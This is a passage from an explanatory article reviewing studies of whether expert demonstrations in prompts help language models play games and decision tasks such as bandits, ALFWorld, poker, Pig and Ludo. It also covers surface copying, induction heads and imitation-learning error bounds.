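The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without five complete UCB runs in the prompt. Some problems had 5 or 20 options with fixed average rewards. In others, the model recommended one of 10 or 30 films to each user in a series, and the best choice depended on the user. The prompt gave all past choices and rewards, either as a list or in processed form. For the films, the processed form included both terms of the UCB formula, so the model only had to add them and pick the film with the largest sum.

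The scores below are win rates across comparisons between methods, not across individual games. Nie and colleagues compared the total rewards of each pair of methods over 30 runs, and a method won if its rewards were significantly higher. Their table and text label the processed history for the fixed options differently, so two starting scores are possible.

| Problem and history | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
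|---|---|---|
| Fixed options, full list | 27.7 → 27.5 | 45.5 → 39.1 |
| Fixed options, processed | 32.2 or 34.8 → 50.2 | 59.6 or 60.0 → 56.4 |
| Films, full list | 0.0 → 3.6 | 7.1 → 7.1 |
| Films, processed | 46.4 → 60.7 | 64.3 → 25.0 |

Flash gained in both settings with a processed history and changed little in the others. Pro never gained, and its largest loss was on the films when the prompt already contained the two numbers it needed. The film win rates come from only 28 comparisons per method, so Pro dropped from 18 wins to 7, and Flash's change from 0.0% to 3.6% is a single win. A small change in reward can also make several significant results insignificant. Pro's drop therefore shows that it did worse relative to the other methods, but not how much reward it lost.

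Pro almost certainly knew the format and the rules in that setting, since it already had the best film score of any prompt without examples. Something about the examples interfered with a simple calculation. Nie and colleagues suspect that their hand-made examples disrupted the larger model's written reasoning, but they didn't test this against other causes, such as the longer prompt.

The choice of examples mattered for Flash too. On the fixed options, it scored 50.2 with examples from an easy problem and 43.0 with examples from a hard one. The easy examples also used a processed history and the hard ones a full list, so either the difficulty or the format of the history could explain the result. Examples from easy problems with 5 options raised Flash's win rate on hard problems with 20 options from 34.0 to 43.0. Flash could not have achieved this gain just by repeating the names of the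 best options in the examples.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, also started from detailed instructions. In their test, a model steers a ball around a simulated 3D arena to collect rewards, using commands to go forward or back, turn and think. The prompt without an example described the objects, showed correct commands and gave tips on distances and angles. The other prompt added one expert solution to a tutorial level, with images, to match a short video that children had watched before playing the same tasks.

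The researchers compared the prompts on the three easiest of ten levels, with four tasks per level and three attempts at each. On the first level, which involves moving towards food, the example made no difference to GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the next two, which involve choosing between rewards and getting around obstacles, it raised GPT-4o's success rate and lowered Gemini's. With the example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on the first level, better on the second and the same on the third.

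That makes three gains, three losses and three ties, about what one would expect if the example had no effect. Each success rate is based on 12 attempts, so even a drop from 12 successes to 8 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Repeated attempts at the same task also add less information than attempts at new ones. Mecattaf and colleagues saw no notable difference overall. The opposite results for GPT-4o and Gemini are therefore weak evidence that the same example helps one model and harms another.

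### Optimal and random demonstrations

These studies all used good expert moves, so they don't show whether the quality of the moves matters. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) compares optimal moves with random ones. Its main task is a simple planning problem in which the player has an energy level from 0 to 9. At each step the player either charges, which loses a little reward, or works, which earns more reward at higher energy. Each action changes the energy level only with some probability, which varies from task to task.

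The researchers fine-tuned an open language model on optimal play from up to 3,200 such tasks, then tested it on 100 new ones with two demonstrations in the prompt. In five-step games, its reward was about 3% below the best possible when the demonstrations showed optimal play and about 20% below when they showed random play.

So this model did use the choices in the examples, unlike the text classifiers of Min and colleagues, whose accuracy fell little when the example answers were random. The difference probably comes from the model's training, which consisted of continuing sequences of optimal play, so following the earlier moves was always a good idea. A model without such training might ignore the example moves, whether they were good or bad.

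The same model without fine-tuning also had two optimal demonstrations in its prompt. It fell 15.9% short in games of five steps, compared with 57.6% for random actions. In games of 15 steps it barely beat random actions, falling 43.2% short compared with 46.4%. The comparison did not include a prompt without examples, however, and the model might have beaten random actions without them.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more demonstrations to help. For a simplified, one-layer model trained on such tasks, they bound the average squared error in its estimate of an action's long-run value by

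A/M + B/N²,

where M is the number of steps in the demonstrations, N is the number of steps in the sequences used for training, and A and B depend on the task. More demonstrations shrink the first term. This doesn't contradict the declines in *LMAct*. The proof assumes that the examples state the true long-run value of every action, while an ordinary demonstration shows only what the expert did and what happened next.

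In their last test, the player has to find a hidden goal on a 10-by-10 grid and gets a reward only for stopping on it. The demonstrations reveal the goal's location, which the board doesn't show, so even a skilled player needs them. The fine-tuned model reached about 95% of the expert's reward on 20 goals that hadn't appeared in training.

### Comparing the cases

The final table gives the main results and the most likely reason for each. Learning the answer format is the best explanation when a capable model scores near zero and improves sharply after seeing how to answer. Learning the expert's strategy is more likely when the model was already giving valid answers, or when the score directly measures how well the model matches the expert's choices. Learning the rules doesn't explain any of the results well on its own, partly because several bare prompts already stated them. These explanations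 are judgements, because no comparison with a bare prompt also tested examples with random legal moves in place of the expert's.

| Task and source | Model | Examples | Tests | Without → with examples | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | A handful | 55 tasks | 5.45% → 89.09% completed | Format |
| Web shopping, Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | A handful | 55 tasks | 81.82% → 70.91% completed | Possibly chance |
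| Doudizhu against RLCard, Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Several | 100 games | 0% → 12% won | Format, perhaps rules |
| Virtual-reality instructions, *ComboBench* | GPT-4o | 5 | 262 scenarios | 0.015 → 0.228 for step order | Format |
| Depth-first search, Yang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 7 | 400 games | 51% → 86% of nodes visited | Format, perhaps rules |
| Depth-first search, Yang and colleagues | Llama2-13B | 7 | 400 games | 66% → 50% of nodes visited | Unclear |
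| Breadth-first search, Yang and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 7 | 400 games | 19% → 77% of nodes visited | Strategy: fewer repeat visits |
| Breadth-first search, Yang and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 400 games | 86% → 52% of nodes visited | Strategy: more repeat visits |
| Number guessing, Yang and colleagues | Gemini Pro | 7 | 400 games | 0% → 43% of guesses follow binary search | Strategy, partly copying |
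| Fixed options, processed history, Nie and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | 30 runs per setting | 32.2 or 34.8 → 50.2 win rate | Strategy |
| Films, processed history, Nie and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 30 runs per setting | 64.3 → 25.0 win rate | Strategy: disrupted calculation |
| 3D arena, levels 2 and 3, Mecattaf and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 | 12 attempts per level | Higher on both | Possibly chance |
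| 3D arena, levels 2 and 3, Mecattaf and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 12 attempts per level | Lower on both | Possibly chance |
| Energy planning, Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuned open model | 2 | 100 tasks | No bare prompt; reward lost is about 20% with random examples, 3% with optimal ones | Strategy |

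## Copying the surface of the examples

A model can reuse the wording, format or moves of its examples without using the reasons behind them. In the tic-tac-toe prompt from the first section, the solved position has X on 1 and 2 and O on 5, and the current one has X on 1 and 9 and O on 5. A model that copied the expert's answer because the text of the two positions is similar would play 3, which blocks X's line in the example but loses in the current position.

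### How a model continues a repeated pattern

Language models process text with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens forward to the current one. Some of them, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains how this takes two layers of the model:

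1. In the first layer, each token picks up a record of the token before it, so B now carries the information that it followed A.
2. When A appears again, the second layer finds the token that carries this record, which is B, and predicts it.

In the tic-tac-toe prompt, A could be the word "takes" and B the number after it. Neither step involves the state of the board.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. Later experiments partly support this. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), blocking this attention pattern in 1% of Llama-3-8B's induction heads hurt its performance about as much as removing those heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small models it examined. Removing the strongest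 one clearly reduced copying in three of them but had little effect in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did as much damage or more. Induction heads therefore seem to be one part of the mechanism. None of these experiments involved games, so the heads' role in copied moves is a plausible guess.

### Frequent and recent actions

A model can copy from its examples even when the new input doesn't closely match them. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often in its examples or near the end of the prompt. If the last example was labelled "Negative", for instance, the model could lean towards "Negative" for the next input. The paper measured this bias by giving the model an input with no content, so nothing in the input could justify a preference.

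Correct moves in a game can be just as unevenly distributed. An expert who crosses several grids from left to right will mostly move right, and a model with a frequency bias might then move right even when the target is on the left.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* tested for this bias in slot-machine problems with 10 options, using histories in which one action appeared many times. The more often an action appeared, the more likely Gemma2 2B was to choose it, even if its rewards had been low. The larger Gemma2 27B mostly avoided this bias, but it kept choosing the most rewarding option it had already tried instead of exploring others.

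Both biases also appear in a model from 2026, Qwen-3.5-9B. In an October 2026 study, *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues gave the model programming problems along with ten of its own earlier attempts at each. The share of its programs that matched one of the ten rose from 16.3% without the attempts in the prompt to 34.3% with them.

When the prompt also gave each attempt's score, 3.0% of new programs matched the best-scoring attempt. Moving that attempt to the end of the list raised the share to more than 13%, and adding five extra copies raised it to 22.8%. An instruction to try something different barely changed the overall rate of copying.

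Li, Hao and Fulop suggest in *Frog Soup* (May 2025) that a reasoning model has a similar bias. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini on the Atari game Frogger, in which the player steers a frog across a road and a river and earns a point for each step up the screen. The prompt gave the position and size of each object, and in some settings also included o3-mini's earlier steps. When the prompt didn't show rewards, adding the last three steps lowered the score from 32 to 29 at medium reasoning effort and from 22 to 15 at high effort. When it did show rewards, the high-effort score fell from 45 with no earlier steps to 35 with three and 20 with all of them.

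Li and colleagues read o3-mini's reasoning and concluded that it favoured risky upward moves partly because it had made many of them before. These were the model's own moves, like the repeated actions in the *LMAct* game Phoenix, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of expert demonstrations.

The evidence is also thin. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, and the score of 45 is the sum of five lives worth 9, 11, 10, 8 and 7 points, so it seems to come from a single game. A difference of 3 or 7 points could easily be chance, though a fall from 45 to 20 is harder to attribute to chance. Moving up is the obvious way to score, so the model might prefer it even without the history. The paper's sample reply doesn't settle this, because its prompt contained no earlier steps and the reply puts the frog in a different place from the prompt.

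Copied actions can't explain every decline in Frogger either. After the 45-point game, o3-mini wrote advice for its next attempt, and with that advice in the prompt it scored 21. Li and colleagues think the advice was too general and left out important details, such as the fact that objects in the frog's own lane vanish from the list.

### Moves the model would not have chosen

Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, also from October 2026, measured copying more directly. It used Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The eight models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than most of the models in the earlier game experiments. Each prompt showed a position, a failed move, a message explaining why it failed, and the position again. The failed moves came from a fixed set, most of them made by altering a correct move.

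The record ought to make the failed move less likely. Gumaan measured this with

G = log P(move before the record) − log P(move after the record),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the failed move. A negative G means that the record made the move more likely. The average was −1.38 per token of the move, equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by about four. When the models always chose the most likely token, they produced the failed move in 23% of cases after the record, compared with 12% before it.

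Nearly all of this increase came from the move appearing in the prompt. The increase was almost the same when Gumaan replaced the failure message with a neutral "Move received." In a smaller test with three models, telling them not to repeat failed moves had no effect, and recording the same failure twice made the move even more likely.

The effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat the failed move. The effect was clear for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost. OLMo 2 1B, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training, showed the effect before any fine-tuning and mostly stopped showing it after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Larger models with more of this kind of training may therefore copy less, but Gumaan tested only one series of checkpoints.

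The most important factor was how likely the move had been before the record. The table shows how often the models produced the failed move when they always chose the most likely token.

| Probability of the move before the record | Produced before | Produced after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Above 30% | 91% | 38% |

The record raised the probability of unlikely moves and lowered that of likely ones. Gumaan had not planned this analysis, but it explains why the fixed set gave a negative G while the models' own likely mistakes gave a positive one. It also shows why deleting failures from the history may be a poor remedy. In complete games played by two of the models, 72% of failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failure when the failures stayed in the history. When the harness deleted them, 94% did, because the model got the same prompt as before and made the same choice again.

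Expert examples also contain moves that the model might not have chosen. If writing a move in the prompt makes the model more likely to play it whatever the position, the model could play an expert's good move in positions where it is bad. Gumaan didn't test this. The effect may be weaker with expert examples, because the failed moves appeared right next to the position in question, whereas an expert's moves usually belong to other positions.

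### Which parts of an example matter

If a model follows an example as a plan, it should do worse when the steps are out of order. Kwon and colleagues tested this by shuffling the middle of each earlier attempt or splicing two attempts together. They used programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks where large penalties can make the average score negative. The table gives Qwen-3.5-9B's average scores with ten attempts in the prompt.

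| Attempts in the prompt | Programming | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| Middle shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Two attempts spliced | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| From another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random actions or code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Scrambling made no clear difference. The ScienceWorld scores varied by up to six points between samples, so the apparent gains there could be chance. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the surface form of an attempt more than on its meaning. But a shuffled attempt still contains the right commands and objects, and a shuffled program still contains useful lines, so the model could have learned which pieces to use while ignoring their order. Random actions were also valid but led to much worse scores, so the format alone wasn't enough.

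The comparison doesn't include a prompt without attempts, so it can't show how much the intact ones helped. In a separate test of six models on programming problems, including five attempts in the prompt didn't improve results for 213 of 360 model-problem pairs. The attempts were also the model's own, and many were poor. Scrambling an expert's solution might do more harm because it would remove more useful information.

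Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, took the opposite approach, keeping useful examples in order but changing how closely they resembled the task. They tested ReAct, a way of prompting in which the examples alternate written thoughts with actions. In ALFWorld, the set of household tasks from the previous section, the usual ReAct prompt has two examples of the same type as the test task, such as cleaning an object. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with this prompt and four variations.

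| Model | Both same type | One of another type | Both of another type | Synonyms in examples | Shortest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 20.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 47.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 60.0 | 6.6 | 50.0 | 43.3 |

Success almost disappeared when both examples came from another type of task. Some of this could be because the examples lacked necessary commands, since an example of putting an object on a table doesn't show how to heat one. But putting away two objects needs no commands beyond those for putting away one, and GPT-3.5 Instruct's success at it still fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed only one object. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest example and generalise badly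 from it.

The synonyms appeared only in the examples. For instance, the examples called a cabinet a "cupboard", while the game still called it a cabinet. A model that copied "cupboard" into a command would refer to an object that didn't exist in the game. This may have happened to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the success rates can't confirm it. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate hardly changed, so not all the models had this weakness.

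Every prompt in this comparison contained examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether badly matched examples are worse than none. The models date from 2024 or earlier. But even the choice between correct solutions can matter a great deal. In the last column, examples of the shortest solutions roughly doubled the success of both GPT-4 versions and lowered that of the other three models.

A rulebook that contains worked examples can lead to the same kind of imitation. In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) asked nine models questions about pictured positions in five board games. The prompt included the rules as text, as images of the illustrated rulebook, or not at all. Text rules helped all nine models. Illustrated rules helped the GPT and Claude models but lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not those of the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

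Peper and colleagues read the models' answers and report that the models sometimes matched the position to a similar-looking illustration and applied that example rigidly. This is a plausible case of surface copying, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because models given the illustrated version also had to read the rules from images, which could itself cause mistakes. A better test would remove the worked examples from the illustrated rulebook and change nothing else.

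The most detailed error analysis covered GPT-4o's answers to 30 questions about one game, Pax Renaissance. The model found the relevant rule for 22 questions with text and 27 with images, and it answered 14 and 15 of these correctly. Its success rate after finding the rule therefore fell from 64% with text to 56% with images, but the number of correct answers barely changed. The extra questions for which it found the rule may have been harder.

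### Separating copying from learning

A cleaner test would change the surface of the examples while keeping every move correct. None of the studies above did this with expert moves in a board game, but tic-tac-toe shows how it could work.

One way to test for copying is to rotate the example boards, which changes the square numbers but not the strategy. After a quarter turn, the example with X on 1 and 2, O on 5 and O taking 3 becomes X on 3 and 6, O on 5 and O taking 9. If a model chooses 3 when given the original example but 9 when given the rotated one, it is probably copying the number, because X already holds 9 in the current position. A model that had learned to block would play equally well with either version.

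Another way is to change how often each kind of move appears. The original examples all show O taking a corner. In these three, which are also correct, O takes an edge:

- X on 1 and 3, O on 5: O takes 2.
- X on 3 and 9, O on 5: O takes 6.
- X on 1 and 7, O on 5: O takes 4.

In the current position, copying any of these answers keeps the game drawn. A model could switch from a losing move to a sound one without understanding the position any better. An evaluator who saw only the higher score might conclude that the model had learned strategy from the examples. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator needs to test the model with both sets of examples and include positions where each set's most common move is wrong.

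An evaluator can test for recency bias by putting the same examples in several orders and counting how often the model plays the move from the last one. The evaluator should reorder only whole positions or episodes, because shuffling the steps within an episode, as Kwon and colleagues did, can pair a correct action with a situation where it is wrong.

To test the effect of wording, the evaluator could rename the moves in the examples and let the harness accept both the old and new names. If the score still fell, rejected commands couldn't be the reason. The ALFWorld synonym test lacked this safeguard.

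The model's move probabilities, if available, can show a shift too small to change the chosen move. The test positions shouldn't appear in the examples, even in rotated form, because the model could then answer correctly by repeating the expert's move without learning a strategy. Rotating the boards won't catch every mistake, since a model that had concluded from the original examples that O belongs in a corner would still choose corners afterward. Comparing the corner examples with the edge examples could expose that error, which comes from learning the wrong rule rather than from copying a number.

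## Learning an over-cautious or incomplete rule from correct moves

A model can infer the wrong rule from an expert's moves even if it ignores the wording of the examples. A few correct moves fit many policies, some much more cautious than the expert's. Expert play can also leave out how to recover from a mistake and what the expert knew when choosing each move.

### Three correct moves in Pig

In the dice game Pig, a player rolls one die as many times as they like on each turn. A roll of 2 to 6 adds that number to the turn's total. A roll of 1 ends the turn and wipes out the turn's total. A player who holds (stops rolling) before then adds the total to their score, so the only decision is when to hold.

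Suppose the turn's total is t. Another roll adds 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 with probability 1/6 each and loses t with probability 1/6. The expected change is

(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 − t)/6 = (20 − t)/6.

Rolling therefore pays below 20, makes no difference at 20 and costs points above it. The total only grows during a turn, so once rolling stops paying it never pays again, and looking one roll ahead is enough. Holding at 20 maximises expected points per turn. (Winning a whole game also depends on both players' scores, which this example ignores.)

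Now suppose a prompt contains three positions with an expert's action in each:

- Turn total 21: hold.
- Turn total 22: hold.
- Turn total 24: hold.

All three moves are correct, but they also fit the rules "hold at 10", "hold at 5" and "hold after the first roll". A hold at 21 shows only that the expert's threshold is 21 or lower. At exactly 20, rolling is as good as holding, so thresholds of 20 and 21 are equally good. Every lower threshold that fits these examples is too cautious.

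The cost follows from a recursion. Let E(t) be the expected points from a turn with total t for a player who holds at n. If t is at least n, E(t) = t. Otherwise

E(t) = [E(t+2) + E(t+3) + E(t+4) + E(t+5) + E(t+6)]/6,

because a roll of 1 contributes nothing. For n = 10, E(9) = (11 + 12 + 13 + 14 + 15)/6 = 10.83, E(8) = 10, E(7) = 9.47, and so on down to E(0) = 6.87. The table gives the result for several thresholds, along with the share of turns that score any points.

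| Hold at | Expected points per turn | Turns that score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (after one roll) | 3.33 | 83% |
| 5 | 4.82 | 75% |
| 10 | 6.87 | 59% |
| 15 | 7.85 | 47% |
| 20 | 8.14 | 38% |

A model that held at 10 would lose about 16% of its expected points. But it would score on more turns than the expert, so an evaluator who counted scoring turns would rank it higher.

This is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes someone else set up the three positions. If the expert had played each turn from the start, the same totals would be more informative. An expert who holds at 24 must have rolled at 18 or more, because nobody can get from 17 to 24 in one roll. The hold at 21 then leaves only thresholds of 19, 20 and 21. A player who holds at 10, for example, never gets past 15. With isolated positions, the model has to work out the earlier rolls, which a demonstration of a whole turn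 would show directly.

Correct moves can also teach a model a rule that is too reckless. Three examples of rolling, at totals of 3, 8 and 12, fit the rule "never hold", but a player who follows that rule always ends up rolling a 1 and scoring nothing.

### Folding in poker

A poker player who folds gives up the hand and any chips already bet on it. At a nine-player table, a good player who acts first folds most hands. Suppose an expert in that seat folds 85% of them, a made-up but realistic figure. If a prompt shows three of these hands picked at random, all three will be folds 61% of the time (0.85³), and the examples will then fit the rule "always fold". That rule matches the expert's move in 85% of these decisions, so it would score well on a move-matching test. In actual play, someone following it would lose the forced bets and almost never win a pot.

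The frequency bias from the previous section could produce similar play, but a model with that bias repeats the common action whatever cards it holds. Here, the model infers from the folds which hands are too weak to play, and gets the cutoff wrong.

The conservative-heuristic hypothesis is that correct but cautious moves in the prompt lead real models to adopt a policy more cautious than the expert's. No published experiment appears to isolate this cause. In Nie and colleagues' bandit problems, expert examples sometimes lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate, but a win rate doesn't show whether the model explored too little. In the Frogger experiments, o3-mini's own earlier moves seemed to encourage risky ones, which is weak evidence of the opposite effect.

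The prompts in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) contained cautious expert moves. Pairs of models had to coordinate in one game after seeing worked examples from three others. In one example the players chose a safe fallback, and in another they retreated after both had entered a bridge that would otherwise have collapsed. Models coordinated much worse with these examples than with a written statement of the principles. The sample was too small to determine whether the examples were better than nothing. Models that saw the examples had to infer the principles themselves, so they could have learned the wrong rule. But the experiment compared success at coordinating, so it can't show whether the examples made the models more cautious.

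A model should be less likely to learn a wrong rule from a large set of expert moves than from a few. *PokerBench* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B outperformed much larger models after fine-tuning on the benchmark's poker training set. This fine-tuning changed the model's weights and used far more examples than a few-shot prompt contains.

A direct test could use six examples from Pig, three holds and three rolls. In both versions of the prompt, the expert holds at 21, 22 and 24. In the first version, the expert rolls at 3, 5 and 7, which leaves every threshold from 8 to 21 possible. In the second, the expert rolls at 16, 18 and 19, which leaves only 20 and 21. If a model held at 12 more often after the first version, frequency bias couldn't be the reason, because both versions contain three holds and three rolls. Copying the example closest to 12 couldn't explain it either, because that example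 is a roll in both versions.

A model may already know that 20 is the usual threshold, in which case neither set of examples would matter. The evaluator could avoid this problem by changing the die. With eight sides, and 1 still losing the turn's points, the break-even total is 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 35, so the examples would need higher totals.

### Partial strategies in poker

A model can play by an incomplete rule even without expert examples in its prompt. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 Good Poker Players?* (2023) found that ChatGPT folded most hands before the first shared cards were dealt and played only very strong ones, although it understood ideas such as the importance of a player's seat. A prompt full of folds does nothing to correct a model that already folds too much.

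Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, examined newer models' reasoning as well as their results. They tested eight models from the Qwen, Llama and OpenAI families by direct prompting, apparently without expert hands in the prompts. The models played two-player versions of Leduc Hold'em, a very small form of poker, and Limit Texas Hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes. In each game, they played 100 hands against each of four programs. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers dealt the same cards twice with the players' positions swapped.

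The strongest opponents were CFR+ and its neural version, DeepCFR. They aim for an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In Leduc, GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost only 8 chips to CFR+. A player can lose up to 14 chips in one hand, so these losses could be due to chance. In Texas Hold'em, GPT-4o lost 167 chips to DeepCFR and o4-mini lost 117, though a player can lose up to 99 in one hand.

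From the models' written reasoning, Dai and colleagues identified three kinds of error:

- **Rules of thumb.** Models relied on surface impressions of a hand instead of working out how often it would win.
- **Wrong facts.** GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about 60% equity, meaning that it would win about 60% of the pot on average.
- **Actions that contradict the reasoning.** Qwen2.5-3B correctly concluded that it should fold a three and a ten, and then raised.

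The first hand looks like excess caution and the last like too little, so the cases don't establish a general habit of folding. The 60% figure is roughly how often a king and a ten win against a random hand. It probably overstates their chances here, because an opponent who has just raised usually holds something better.

Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 samples of each model's reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc, o4-mini scored 1.80 for game-theoretic reasoning, 1.56 for factual accuracy and 1.85 for acting on its reasoning. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.53, 0.18 and 1.53. Larger models generally did better, but factual errors remained.

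In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples that paired CFR+ moves with professional-style explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, with either self-play results or rewards based on a solver's assessment of each action. The table shows the model's average result in Leduc against the four programs.

| Training | Average chips | Game-theoretic reasoning | Factual accuracy |
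|---|---|---|---|
| None | −73.0 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Solver-based rewards only | −59.3 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Expert examples, then self-play | −111.6 | 1.89 | 0.88 |
| Expert examples, then solver-based rewards | −44.8 | 1.93 | 1.06 |

After training on expert examples and then self-play, the model's reasoning in Leduc poker sounded nearly professional, but its facts were no more accurate and it lost more chips than before. The examples may not be the only cause, because self-play came after them, and the same examples gave the best result when followed by solver-based rewards. In Kuhn poker, an even simpler game, examples followed by self-play improved results. Still, in Leduc the model learned to talk like an expert without learning the calculations behind what experts say. Examples in a prompt could have the same effect, but this experiment changed the model's weights.

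*PokerSkill* (2026) likewise reports that models with a bare prompt play far below expert level, even though their training data includes strategy books and expert commentary. It suggests that the models misread the game state, apply the wrong strategic idea, or choose invalid actions.

### Half a strategy in Ludo

The gaps are easier to see in Ludo, where players race four pieces around a board. A new piece can enter only on a roll of 6, and landing on an opponent's piece sends it back to the start. For *LudoBench*, Jain and Kumar (2026) built 480 positions that each force a particular choice. They gave six models the rules and the position but no examples, and compared the models' choices with those of a search program that looks two levels ahead.

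All six agreed with the program only 40–46% of the time. This number is hard to interpret by itself, because a player who picked at random between two pieces would agree half the time. The program is also imperfect, since it won only 59% of 200 games against a simple one-step strategy. The results for particular choices are more informative.

| Choice | Search program | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
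|---|---|---|---|
| Bring out a new piece on a 6, rather than move one already out | 100% | 5% | 88% |
| Bring a piece home, rather than capture | 100% | 88% | 0% |

Both models almost always made legal moves, but each used only half of the program's strategy. Jain and Kumar call models like Haiku finishers and models like DeepSeek-Chat builders. The finishers were weak at capturing. When the choice was between capturing and merely entering the last stretch towards home, the program captured 98% of the time and Haiku only 20%.

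These results suggest how an expert's correct moves could fail to help. If a prompt showed Haiku several positions in which the program brought a piece home, the examples would match what Haiku already does and wouldn't lead it to bring out new pieces. An evaluator could test this by showing Haiku only examples of bringing pieces home, only examples of bringing out new ones, or a mixture. Jain and Kumar didn't try any of these, and the models they used are now old.

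The effects of other additions to the prompt are hard to predict. When Haiku had to choose between a capture and a safe square, it captured 66% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 88% when told to play safely, so cautious instructions don't always produce cautious play. When Qwen-Plus was told that an opponent had recently captured one of its pieces, it changed its move on 33% of otherwise identical boards.

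### Mistakes the expert never made

Even a model that correctly infers the expert's rule from the example positions may have no rule to follow in other positions. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never faces two threats at once, so its games never show how to respond to them. In the position from the first section, a model that takes the losing corner soon faces two threats. It should still block one in case the opponent overlooks the other.

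Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. They studied imitation learning, in which a program learns to predict an expert's action from recorded play. Suppose that, averaged over the T steps of a game, the program disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the positions that the expert reaches. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J here stands for total cost, so that lower is better, then

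J(program) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

With ε = 0.02 and T = 40, the extra cost can be as high as 0.02 × 40² = 32. It would be only εT = 0.8 if each mistake added one point and had no later effect, and if the program made mistakes at the same rate in its own games.

A 2% error rate can lead to a loss of 32 points only in an extreme case. Suppose the program goes wrong on the first step in 80% of games and makes no later mistakes on the expert's path. Averaged over 40 steps, that is a 2% error rate. If the first mistake ruins all 40 steps, the expected loss is 0.8 × 40 = 32 points. If instead the program had a 2% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovered, it would lose about 12.8 points on average. This is far below the maximum, but 16 times the loss from isolated mistakes.

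How costly mistakes are depends on whether the player can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a second bound,

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + uεT,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert plays on from there. In this bound, ε is the error rate in positions that the program itself reaches. In Pig, for example, a player who holds once at 10 instead of continuing to 20 gives up about 2.8 points on average, and the next turn starts afresh. In chess, a lost queen stays lost. When u is as large as T, the second bound is no better than the first.

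Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, is designed to lower the program's error rate in the positions its own play leads to. The program plays, the expert names the correct action in each resulting position, and the program trains on those answers as well. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, adapted the idea to language models that fix software bugs. They found that a model fine-tuned on expert runs drifted further from the situations in those runs as a task went on. So they let the model start a task, handed over to an expert model at a random point in the first 30 turns, and trained the first model on the expert's turns. In one run, the model spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert took over and fixed it.

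This raised the success rate, in relative terms, by 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion, compared with training on complete expert runs. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) tests a similar method on newer Qwen3 models.

Later theory makes the quadratic bound less alarming for some kinds of training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions. The expert must always choose the same action in a given position, the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy and use one policy at every step, and training must penalise low probabilities for the expert's actions. The learner's shortfall is then at most roughly proportional to

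T log|Π| / n,

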